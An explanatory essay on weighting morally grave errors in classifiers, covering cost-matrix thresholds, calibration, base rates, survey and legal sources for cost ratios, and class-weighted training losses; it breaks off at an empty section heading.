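# Weighting Morally Grave Errors in Machine Perception and Classification

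## What does putting a cost on an error do to a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, pedestrian or background for a patch of a camera image, and armed or unarmed for a visitor at a scanner. Some of its mistakes are graver than others. A car that brakes for a shadow annoys its passengers, but one that fails to brake for a child may kill the child. Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that takes such differences into account, mainly by assigning a number to each kind of error and choosing the decisions that minimize the expected total. The arithmetic is old and simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers.

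The simplest classifier is a detector with two possible answers. It can err by reporting something that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm) or by failing to report something that is there (a false negative, or miss). Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give two standard cases in which a miss is far worse. If a doctor overlooks a cancer, the patient may die, whereas a false alarm leads to more tests. At an airport, letting a bomb through does more damage than searching an innocent passenger.

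Most modern detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 for each case, and the engineer or operator must choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a positive. The usual default is 0.5, which is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Judging a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is also appropriate only under that condition. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that in criminal sentencing, accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. The paper also surveys 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and finds that accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at the two conferences outside healthcare.

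### From costs to a threshold

A cost matrix is a table that gives the cost of each possible decision for each possible correct answer. With two possible answers, it has four cells.

| | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | c_TN (correct) | c_FN (miss) |
| Report a positive | c_FP (false alarm) | c_TP (correct) |

Suppose the detector gives a case probability p of being positive. Reporting it has an expected cost of p × c_TP + (1 − p) × c_FP. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × c_FN + (1 − p) × c_TN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the first and last terms vanish, and reporting is cheaper whenever

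(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, that is, whenever p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the optimal threshold. If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01, so the system should report a pedestrian even when the chance that one is there is only 2%. It can therefore be rational to act as though the less likely possibility were true. If a false alarm is instead four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8.

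The standard statement of this theory comes from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, kept all four cells and arrived at the general threshold

(c_FP − c_TN) / (c_FP − c_TN + c_FN − c_TP).

Multiplying every cell by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every cell, leaves this fraction unchanged, so only relative costs matter. Setting a threshold for moral harms therefore doesn't require pricing a death in dollars, but it does require the hard judgment of how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one death.

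The matrix must also be coherent, which for Elkan means that a false alarm costs more than correct silence and a miss costs more than a correct report. If either condition fails, the best policy ignores the evidence. Suppose an airport's matrix omits the harm of searching an innocent passenger and sets that cost at zero. The numerator is then zero, so the threshold is zero and the lowest-cost policy is to search everybody.

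A subtler mistake is to measure different cells from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in the cost matrix published with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. The matrix charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not that person would have repaid, so the two cells for refusal should be equal. The error shows up in the totals. With four applicants, one for each cell, the bank gains 1 on the good loan, loses 5 on the bad one and ends 4 down. Four good loans would leave it 4 up, a difference of 8, but the published matrix charges 6 for the first group and 0 for the second, a difference of only 6. The error doesn't change the best decision for any single applicant, because the gap between lending and refusing is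 still 1 for a good applicant and 5 for a bad one, but it does distort comparisons between groups with different shares of defaulters.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, approving an honest one earns it 2%, refusing an honest one costs 20 dollars in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars. Under the general formula, the bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a 20-dollar payment only once it passes about 34%. The main attraction of keeping costs in the threshold is that the bank can use the same detector for both payments. Engineers can also build costs into the training loss, or limit one kind of error without assigning costs at all.

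### Why the probabilities have to be right

The derivation assumes that p is a real probability, but a score between 0 and 1 may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are positive. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 forecasts by the stated chance of rain. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were somewhat low. This kind of check requires many forecasts and can't be done on a single one.

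Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived the exact cost of poor calibration. A wrong score adds no cost when it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. When the two fall on opposite sides, the extra cost per case is the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, multiplied (if correct decisions are free) by the sum of the two error costs. At the 99 to 1 ratio, if a group of cases scores 0.02 but only 0.5% are positive, the system reports them all at an average cost of 0.995 false alarms per case, when reporting none would have cost 0.495. If a group scores 0.005 but 3% are positive, the system reports none, and each case costs on average two false alarms more than if it had been reported.

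These are errors of one and a half and two and a half percentage points. They would rarely change a decision at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.01 they change it for whole groups of cases. Grave harms generally raise this problem, because the worse a miss is, the closer the threshold is to zero and the more precisely the system has to distinguish between small probabilities. Probabilities in this range are also harder to check, since a sample of 1,000 cases with a true probability of 1% would be expected to contain about ten positives, give or take three.

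A real example from medicine uses a less extreme threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that British doctors have used to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with 20% as the traditional threshold for treatment. The two models rank patients about equally well. Given one patient who develops the disease and one who does not, the chance of scoring the first higher is 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But Framingham overestimates risk. At the 20% threshold, it selects 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selects 110. A hospital that chose on ranking alone would pick Framingham and treat nearly twice as many men.

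Miscalibrated scores can be handled in two ways. One is to recalibrate them, using labelled cases to learn a correction from raw scores to observed frequencies. The other is to leave the scores alone and move the threshold to the score that corresponds to the desired true frequency. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two lead to the same decisions as long as the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Both need the same estimate of how scores relate to frequencies. The repair doesn't have to cover the whole scale. For a fixed cost ratio, according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), it only has to ensure that cases scoring above the threshold have a true frequency above it and cases scoring below the threshold have a true frequency below it.

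Calibration is also not enough on its own. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. Real systems have a milder version of this problem because calibration concerns averages. Suppose a detector gives 0.02 to every member of a group, half of whom have a true probability of 0.039 and half 0.001. The score is right on average. With errors weighted 99 to 1, the system reports the whole group, though it should report only the first half. Separating the two halves takes a better model, because they have the same score and no threshold can divide them.

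The reliability of current systems' probabilities depends on the task, and a vendor's description is weak evidence of it. Jev, which entered early access in September 2026, returns probabilities over a set of options that the user supplies, and its vendor describes it as calibrated. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested it on five public datasets. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 9.5 percentage points on financial sentiment and 27.9 on hate speech, the two worst results of the five. An evidence audit, *Typed Decision Models* (2026), reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and that one study found none below 0.01 in 2.4 million answers. At a cost ratio of 999 to 1 the threshold is 0.001, lower than any score in that study, so the rule would report every case. Iqbal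 and colleagues did find probabilities of zero on options that were correct, and any threshold above zero would miss those.

Older image classifiers tended to be overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer ones tend to be underconfident. In a two-class detector, underconfidence pushes small probabilities upwards, which causes extra false alarms when the threshold is low. On familiar images, rescaling the outputs of one such network, ConvNeXt, with a single fitted number cut its average calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, however, every correction the team tried left another network, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without correction. A road camera is in much the same position in weather that its calibration data never included.

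### Why the base rate can sink a good detector

Calibration can also fail when only the proportion of positives changes. Engineers often train on a set that is half positives and half negatives, because positives are rare in life and training requires enough examples of them. Elkan proved how to convert the resulting probabilities for a population with a different proportion of positives, assuming that positives and negatives each look the same as they did in training. The conversion divides the new odds of a positive in the population by the old ones and multiplies the case's odds by the result. For a model trained on balanced data, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is positive in use, those odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of 0.0098, which is just below the 0.01 threshold.

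Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changing the mix of classes on 30 medical imaging tasks. They developed their networks against balanced test data and then shifted the mix, up to a ratio of ten to one. As the mix shifted, calibration worsened and the thresholds that had been best were no longer so. Recalibrating with only an estimate of the new base rate lowered the expected cost by a quarter on average, with all errors weighted equally. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, one mentioned recalibration.

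When positives are very rare, a good detector can produce far more false alarms than hits, even if the base rate it assumes is correct. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. It catches 95% of the positives and raises a false alarm on 1% of the negatives, which most people would call good performance. It yields 95 hits, 5 misses and 9,999 false alarms. The table compares its total cost with those of two policies that need no detector, in units of one false alarm.

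| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 99 to 1 | Cost at 999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| Use the detector | 5 | 9,999 | 10,494 | 14,994 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

Even when a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, using the detector does more harm than having none. At 999 to 1, it is far better than having none. The break-even ratio is about 105 to 1, where the 95 hits prevent as much harm as the 9,999 false alarms cause. Flagging everything becomes the least harmful policy only when a miss is as bad as roughly 198,000 false alarms. The threshold rule gives the same result for the detector at 99 to 1. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are genuine, so a flagged case has a 0.94% probability of being genuine, and at that ratio it needs more than 1% to be worth reporting.

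So a detector with a fixed yes-or-no output is worth using only if the cost ratio exceeds the number of false alarms it raises per hit. That number depends heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 of the million cases were positive instead of 100, the same detector would be worth using at cost ratios above about 10.5 to 1.

If the detector produces scores, raising the threshold is better than switching it off. Suppose a stricter setting caught only 60 of the 100 positives but cut the false alarms to 1,000. At 99 to 1 the total cost would be 4,960, about half the cost of flagging nothing. A detector with calibrated scores and the right threshold never has a higher expected cost than flagging nothing, because it flags only cases where an alarm does not raise the expected cost. The detector in the table loses at 99 to 1 because somebody set its operating point without considering costs or base rates.

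The best-known study of this trade-off is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It considered lie-detector screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported. A suspicious setting would catch 8 spies and implicate 1,598 loyal employees, while a lenient one would catch 2 and implicate 39. The better choice depends on how much worse a missed spy is than a false accusation. If it is less than about 20 times as bad, neither setting is better than having no test. If it is between 20 and 260 times as bad, the lenient setting does the least total harm, even though it misses 8 of the 10 spies. Above 260, the suspicious setting does the least.

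The National Research Council left the weighing to elected officials and did not name a ratio, but it judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff. It also calculated that the base rate matters more than the test's accuracy or threshold. There are about 1,000 times as many false alarms per hit when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when one in two is, so a test that helps with a short list of criminal suspects may be worthless for screening a workforce.

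Software detectors have the same problem. Axelsson (1999) showed that the false-alarm rate limits systems that watch computer networks for intruders, and that it would have to be about 1 in 100,000 before an alarm was good evidence of an intrusion. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, calculated the share of false alerts when one image in 100 is synthetic. Nearly nine in ten alerts from a combined system would be false, against fewer than half from one detector used alone, because the combined system's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. At that base rate, the two systems ranked in the opposite order from the main results.

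A grave harm raises the cost ratio, but it justifies a detector only if that ratio exceeds the number of false alarms per hit, which can run to hundreds for rare events. Even this test overstates the detector's value, because it assumes that every hit prevents the whole harm. If guards arrive too late half the time, each hit prevents half as much harm on average, and the break-even ratio in the worked example doubles to about 210 to 1. The test also gives the ten-thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, though by then responders may have stopped believing the alarms.

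## Where can the cost figures come from when the harm is moral?

The threshold rule needs a cost ratio, which the data used to train a detector don't contain. A bank can look up how much it loses to fraudulent payments, but there is no record of how many needless searches are as bad as one missed gun. People have tried to derive the ratio from an inherited maxim, surveys, thresholds already in use, and cost-benefit analyses of individual cases. The resulting ratios can differ by a factor of a hundred, even for a single kind of harm.

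### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known figure comes from criminal law. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a conviction counts as a positive, this ratio makes a false positive ten times as bad as a false negative, and the threshold rule gives 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. Jurors who followed it would convict only when they put the probability of guilt above about 91%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi argue in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* that courts should adopt this kind of standard. They collect judges' statements of such ratios from the case law of all fifty US states and the federal courts, treat them as estimates of the underlying costs, and urge judges to give jurors the resulting percentage.

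One objection is that Blackstone's ten was not a measurement. The legal scholar Michael Risinger, quoted on the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence, thinks Blackstone meant only that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, and happened to choose ten to make the point. Even read literally, the maxim implies only that a wrongful conviction is worse than ten wrongful acquittals. It could be as bad as fifty, so 0.91 is at most a lower limit.

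The ratio of a court's errors depends on its mix of cases as well as on the ratio of costs, so a threshold of 0.91 doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Suppose the evidence makes 900 defendants each 95% likely to be guilty and another 100 each 20% likely. The court convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 20 are guilty. Now suppose that 100 defendants are at 95% and 900 are at 90%. The court convicts 5 innocent people and acquits 810 guilty ones, a ratio of 162 wrongful acquittals to 1 wrongful conviction, even though the threshold and the judgment about costs haven't changed. To keep the ratio of errors at ten to one, a court would have to move its threshold whenever the mix of cases changed, and would treat defendants with equally strong evidence against them differently.

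The maxim may also be mainly a lawyers' norm. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 12,000 people in national samples and found that most Americans consider false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, which would imply a threshold of 0.5. A sizeable minority thought false acquittals worse. By contrast, in a poll reported in the Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio*, 55% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats said it was worse to imprison 20,000 innocent people than to let 20,000 guilty people go free. Because the two numbers were equal, that answer shows only that these respondents' ratio is above one. Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*, describes public support for Blackstone's priority as falling worldwide.

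The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed replacing the maxim with measured costs. According to a critical reply, *Reducing Error* (2018), Laudan extrapolated error rates from data he admitted were meagre, concluded that false acquittals are a much bigger problem than false convictions, and called for imprisoning many more people for longer. Measurement would improve on the maxim if the data were good. With poor data, it can replace a vague but widely debated norm with a precise number that nobody has good reason to believe.

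### Asking the people who bear the errors

Researchers have asked this question most directly in cancer screening. It is a favourable case because the same person may suffer a false alarm or be saved by a correct one, and so has a strong claim to set the relative weight of false alarms and missed cancers.

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, mailed a questionnaire to 800 women and analysed the answers of 479 who had never had breast cancer. When asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved, 63% accepted 500 or more and 37% accepted 10,000 or more. The team's best estimate of the actual number was between 30 and 200. Tolerance was no lower among the 76 women who had gone through a biopsy that found no cancer, 39% of whom accepted 10,000 or more.

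A woman who accepts exactly 500 false positives per life saved should want an alarm whenever it has more than about a 0.2% chance of saving a life. If she accepts 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. The respondents probably did not have such precise preferences, since 62% did not want to take false positives into account at all when deciding about screening. They were also wealthier and better educated than the general population, and almost all were white.

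In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) studied bowel cancer scans using a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between described options instead of naming a number. An "enhanced" scan would find 95% of cancers instead of 85%, or one more cancer for every 5,000 people scanned. It would also raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The number of extra false alarms varied between questions from zero to 4,250, and the team worked out the highest number that each participant would accept.

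The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives for one extra cancer found, and the median health professional 1,250. Since 4,250 was the highest number offered, the patients' true figure may be higher. The team had told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 procedures, so the median patient was accepting eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. For polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, the median patient accepted only 22 extra false positives and the median professional 6. A ratio for one kind of miss therefore can't be applied to another, even within the same scan.

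A recent British experiment gives a much lower number. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 adults to choose between two screening programmes and no screening. They described each programme by its effects on 1,000 people over a lifetime, including deaths prevented, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnoses (cancers found that would never have caused illness). In the statistical model they fitted to the choices, preventing one death has about 140 times the weight of avoiding one false positive. The published coefficients are heavily rounded, so the ratio could be from about 110 to 200.

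About two-thirds of the participants behind that average belonged to a group that the model predicts would choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths and brought only harms. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms. People who want a test with no medical benefit may value reassurance or may not believe the description, but either way their choices do not show how many false alarms they would accept to save a life. Some participants may also have misunderstood the task. Most found it difficult, and the team had removed its comprehension questions because people found them intimidating and dropped out. The members of the public who advised on the design had recommended leaving out the harms.

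These surveys show that most people put the ratio for a missed cancer far above one, but they do not establish it to within a factor of ten. Some of the spread comes from the units, since finding one more cancer is not the same as saving one life, but the form of the question and the range of numbers offered also affect the answers.

### Working back from an accepted threshold

It may be easier to ask people when they would act than to ask how they compare two harms. *Decision curve analysis*, introduced by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin in 2006, applies the threshold rule in reverse, using the risk at which a person would act to work out how they weigh the harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so for him a missed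 cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The method then uses that exchange rate to score a test. If p_t is the threshold probability and n the number of patients,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

The last factor converts unnecessary biopsies into the same unit as cancers found. Vickers and colleagues applied the formula to 740 men with a raised blood marker, of whom 192 had cancer. At a 20% threshold, biopsying all of them has a net benefit of 0.26 − 0.74 × 0.25, or about 0.07. This is as good as finding 7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. At a 30% threshold, the net benefit of the same policy is about −0.06, which is worse than biopsying nobody.

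The method's main advantage is that people can sometimes use it without agreeing on a ratio. Vickers and colleagues thought that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, which corresponds to cost ratios from 9 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. Across that range, using a statistical model to select men for biopsy did better than biopsying everyone or no one. A hospital could therefore adopt the model without agreeing on a ratio, though it would still need a threshold to decide which men to biopsy.

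Working backwards from a threshold is a weaker source of moral judgments, because it can only recover the judgment the threshold already contains. The traditional 20% threshold for treating cardiovascular risk implies a ratio of 4 to 1, whether or not the doctors who use it would agree. An engineer who leaves a pedestrian detector at the default of 0.5 has implicitly treated a missed pedestrian as no worse than a false alarm. The method is a good way to expose such commitments, but a threshold chosen out of habit can't justify the ratio derived from it.

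### Costs that differ from case to case

So far each kind of error has had a single cost, except in Elkan's example of card fraud, where the cost depended on the size of the payment. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, extend this idea to decisions about people. They use Elkan's general formula for the threshold, but let every cost in it depend on the characteristics of the person and the case. The policymaker has to supply a formula for each cost. Babii and colleagues note that these formulas are "typically not estimated" from the data but come from a policymaker's preferences or a separate cost-benefit analysis.

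They tried the method on the decision to jail or release defendants before trial, using 11,181 records from Broward County, Florida. A positive was a person who reoffended violently within two years. The costs came from a published cost-benefit analysis of pretrial detention and depended on the alleged crime and the length of detention, among other things. Weighting a standard statistical model by these costs lowered the total cost by about 12%, from 6,680 to 5,909. Among the 2,298 defendants in the reported results, the weighted model would have detained 28 more people who went on to reoffend and 38 more who did not.

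Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost figures. Under Blackstone's ratio, 38 more wrongful detentions would be as bad as 380 more mistaken releases, so avoiding 28 mistaken releases would not come close to justifying them. Blackstone was writing about punishment, and a few weeks in jail before trial is a smaller harm than a long sentence, so ten to one may be too strict here. But taking the figures from a cost-benefit analysis would still involve a moral choice. Pricing detention by lost wages, for example, would count jailing an unemployed person as less harmful than jailing someone with a salary.

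The framework also lets a policymaker count harm to a disadvantaged group more heavily. Doing so changes who is detained only if it changes the relative costs of the two errors, for instance by doubling the cost of wrongful detention alone. Babii and colleagues allow for separate weights of this kind. Doubling all the costs for one group would leave the best decision for each member the same because, as Elkan showed, multiplying every cell of a cost matrix by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

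### Can the modeller leave the costs to someone else?

All these methods require somebody to make a value judgment, and the people who build a classifier may feel that they should not be the ones to make it. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1950s under the name "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.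 Rudner also wondered what probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The probability might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low to vaccinate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify the use. Wrongly accepting it therefore has no single cost, because the cost depends on the action taken. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, which bears on many different decisions.

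Jeffrey's position corresponds to separating a probability model from its threshold. The model outputs p, as the scientist does, and the user, who knows what action will follow and how serious the errors would be, chooses the threshold. Two users with different cost ratios can share one model, just as the owner of the monkeys and the parents of the children can share one probability.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a hypothesis's probability as p means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgment. This argument is not very convincing for a single score. A scientist can be 98% confident of something without first accepting a theory about that confidence, and a network can output 0.02 without anyone endorsing the number. The argument is more convincing when a company releases a detector and describes its scores as calibrated,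 because someone has then accepted a claim on limited evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on how the scores will be used, since a threshold near zero leaves much less room for error than one of 0.5.

Douglas, a philosopher who rejects the ideal of value-free science, takes the argument further. She replies to Jeffrey that the risk of error arises throughout an investigation, including in the choice of methods and the classification of unclear observations, so values have already influenced the evidence by the time anyone calculates a probability. Machine learning involves many such choices. When an annotator can't tell whether a blurred shape is a person, the labelling instructions have to cover the case. Labelling it as a person will tend to raise the scores of similar shapes later, while discarding the image leaves the model with fewer examples of the cases in which a miss is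 likely. Engineers also decide in which weather to collect calibration data and when to stop testing. Users who later choose a threshold may never learn about these decisions.

*Epistemic Virtues*, a later reply, denies that Rudner's paper establishes the claim in its title. For classifiers, though, separating the probability from the threshold is fairly clearly worthwhile, because it lets people see and change the largest value judgment. The separation doesn't make the model free of values, and nobody can use it as an excuse when the system acts by itself. A car that brakes automatically doesn't report a probability to anybody, so whoever sets its threshold decides how to weigh the errors.

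### Infinite costs and conflicting ratios

Some people refuse to give any ratio because they think no number of false alarms could be as bad as a death. If the cost of a miss is infinite, the threshold c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) falls to zero, and the system has to report every case with any chance of being positive, so a car would brake for every shadow. If a wrongful conviction has infinite cost, the threshold rises to one, and a court would have to acquit everyone because evidence is never conclusive.

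Unlike an infinite cost, even a very large finite cost leaves some probability of success below which the effort is not worthwhile. Jeffrey gives an example in which success is worth about 1,000 times the effort of trying, so it is rational to try when the chance of success is only 0.001, but not when the chance is below roughly that level.

Infinite costs also make it impossible to compare imperfect systems. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians and one that misses 90% both have an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs can't show that the first is better. If a false alarm can also kill, as when an emergency stop causes a crash behind the car, the threshold becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. The results of Babii and colleagues require every loss to be finite because the proofs need an upper bound on the damage a wrong decision can do.

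People who refuse to trade may not place infinite value on avoiding a miss. In the bowel cancer experiment, 27 of the 72 patients and 3 of the 50 professionals preferred the more sensitive scan however many false alarms it produced, up to the maximum on offer. The team reminded participants who refused to trade of the harms of unnecessary colonoscopies before recording the refusal, and 16 of the 47 who had initially refused then found a level at which they would trade. The others may have a ratio above 4,250. In the earlier example of a million cases, flagging everything became the least harmful policy only at a ratio of about 198,000 to 1, so a person can place an extremely high value on avoiding misses without being committed to flagging everybody.

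Disagreement between finite ratios is harder to resolve. At the patients' median of 4,250, a scan should report a possible cancer when its probability is above about 0.02%, while at the professionals' median of 1,250 the threshold is about 0.08%. If the probability is 0.05%, the scan should report the possible cancer by the patients' median but not by the professionals'. Taking the mean of everyone's ratios doesn't work if even one is infinite, because the mean is then infinite too. Boone and colleagues used medians, which allowed them to include the people who refused to trade, but a median doesn't reflect how far the other ratios are from it.

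Laypeople do not always care more about misses than professionals do. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, a set of choice experiments in England, found the reverse. The researchers calculated how much more reliable a test's positive results would have to be to make up for its negative results being correct 96% of the time instead of 99.9%. The answer was 12.5 percentage points for the public and 32.4 for general practitioners, so the doctors gave more weight to missed cancers.

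Boone and colleagues ask whose weightings should count. They point out that clinicians best understand the consequences of testing, but patients undergo the tests and society pays for them. In screening, the same patient faces both kinds of error. In a criminal trial, a wrongful conviction sends the defendant to prison, while other people may become victims after a wrongful acquittal, so defendants and potential victims have reason to prefer different ratios between the weights of the two errors.

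One proposed answer is the veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose a rule without knowing which position they will occupy. The legal scholar Nicholas Scurich has studied it in connection with Blackstone ratios. According to the summary of his article reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015), jurists have historically considered wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals, while college students seem largely indifferent between the two errors. The veil removes one source of bias, since nobody can favour a position they know to be their own. People can still differ in how much they fear each outcome, and they can weigh only the harms that the question mentions, so their choice ignores anyone left out of the cost matrix.

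## Should costs go into training, or only into the threshold afterwards?

An engineer who has settled on a cost ratio can use it to set the threshold applied to a finished model's output. The ratio can also go into the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that worse errors count for more as the model learns. In theory, both approaches lead to the same decisions, but in practice they often don't. Putting the costs into training is common, but it can give worse results even on the cost-weighted measure it was meant to improve.

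### What class weighting does to the output

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which charges −log p_y for each training example, where p_y is the probability that the model gave to the correct class y. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. Class weighting multiplies the charge for every example of a class by a fixed number, so the loss becomes

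−w_y log p_y.

The weights also change which output is best. Suppose the true probability of each class k, for a given input, is q_k. The average weighted loss is then −Σ w_k q_k log p_k. Dividing it by the sum of all the w_k q_k doesn't affect which output is best, and turns it into the ordinary cross-entropy of a case whose class probabilities are proportional to w_k q_k. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities, so the best output under weighting is

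p_y = w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k.

With two classes, a weight of 99 on positives and 1 on negatives, the formula gives these outputs:

| True probability of a positive | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output under 99 to 1 weights | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The output of a weighted model is therefore not a probability, and a doctor who read 0.92 as a 92% chance of disease would be badly misled. But with a 99 to 1 weighting, the output passes 0.5 exactly when the true probability passes 0.01, which is also where the threshold rule would put the cut-off. A model that learned perfectly would make the same decisions whether the costs went into training or only into the threshold.

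An engineer who puts the costs into both the training loss and the threshold counts them twice. If the loss uses class weights of 99 to 1 and the system also reports every case with an output above 0.01, it will report cases whose true probability is only about 0.0001, as if a miss were as bad as 9,801 false alarms. Before applying a cost-based threshold to a weighted model, the engineer should undo the weighting by dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling the results to add up to one.

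### Choosing a label and learning to tell cases apart

Real models learn imperfectly, and the loss affects what they learn. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) treats training as an economic problem of incentives. It separates learning to tell cases apart from choosing a label based on what was learned. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for choosing a label but can weaken the incentive to learn. An incentive to learn here means that the loss falls when the model gets better at distinguishing cases. Training changes the model in ways that lower the loss, so a distinction that barely lowers it has little influence on the model.

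Suppose that half the X-rays in some group show pneumonia, and the model can't yet distinguish them from the rest. It then learns a feature that divides the group into two equal parts, one with a 90% chance of pneumonia and one with a 10% chance. Ordinary cross-entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325, a drop of 0.368. With 99 to 1 weights, scaled to average one, the loss falls from 0.056 to 0.039, a drop of 0.017. This drop is only about a twentieth as large because the weighted model was already giving the whole group an output of 0.99, and the feature changes that only to 0.999 for one part and 0.92 for the other.

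Autor and colleagues write that increasing all the weights together would not solve the problem, because engineers would have to compensate by taking smaller training steps.

However, at 99 to 1, the system should report a case whether the chance of pneumonia is 10% or 90%, so a loss that hardly distinguishes the two may simply be ignoring an irrelevant difference. The decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 1%. Suppose a group averages 1% and the model learns to divide it into halves at 0.1% and 1.9%. The weighted loss falls by 0.0057 and the ordinary loss by 0.0050, so here weighting gives a slightly larger reward for learning. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it could be the better policy where the initial learning is very easy.

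The theory therefore doesn't show that weighting must do harm. Weighting would do harm if a network had to learn coarse distinctions before it could learn fine ones. That is plausible, because the features that separate obvious pneumonia from healthy lungs probably also help with faint cases.

### The X-ray and photograph experiments

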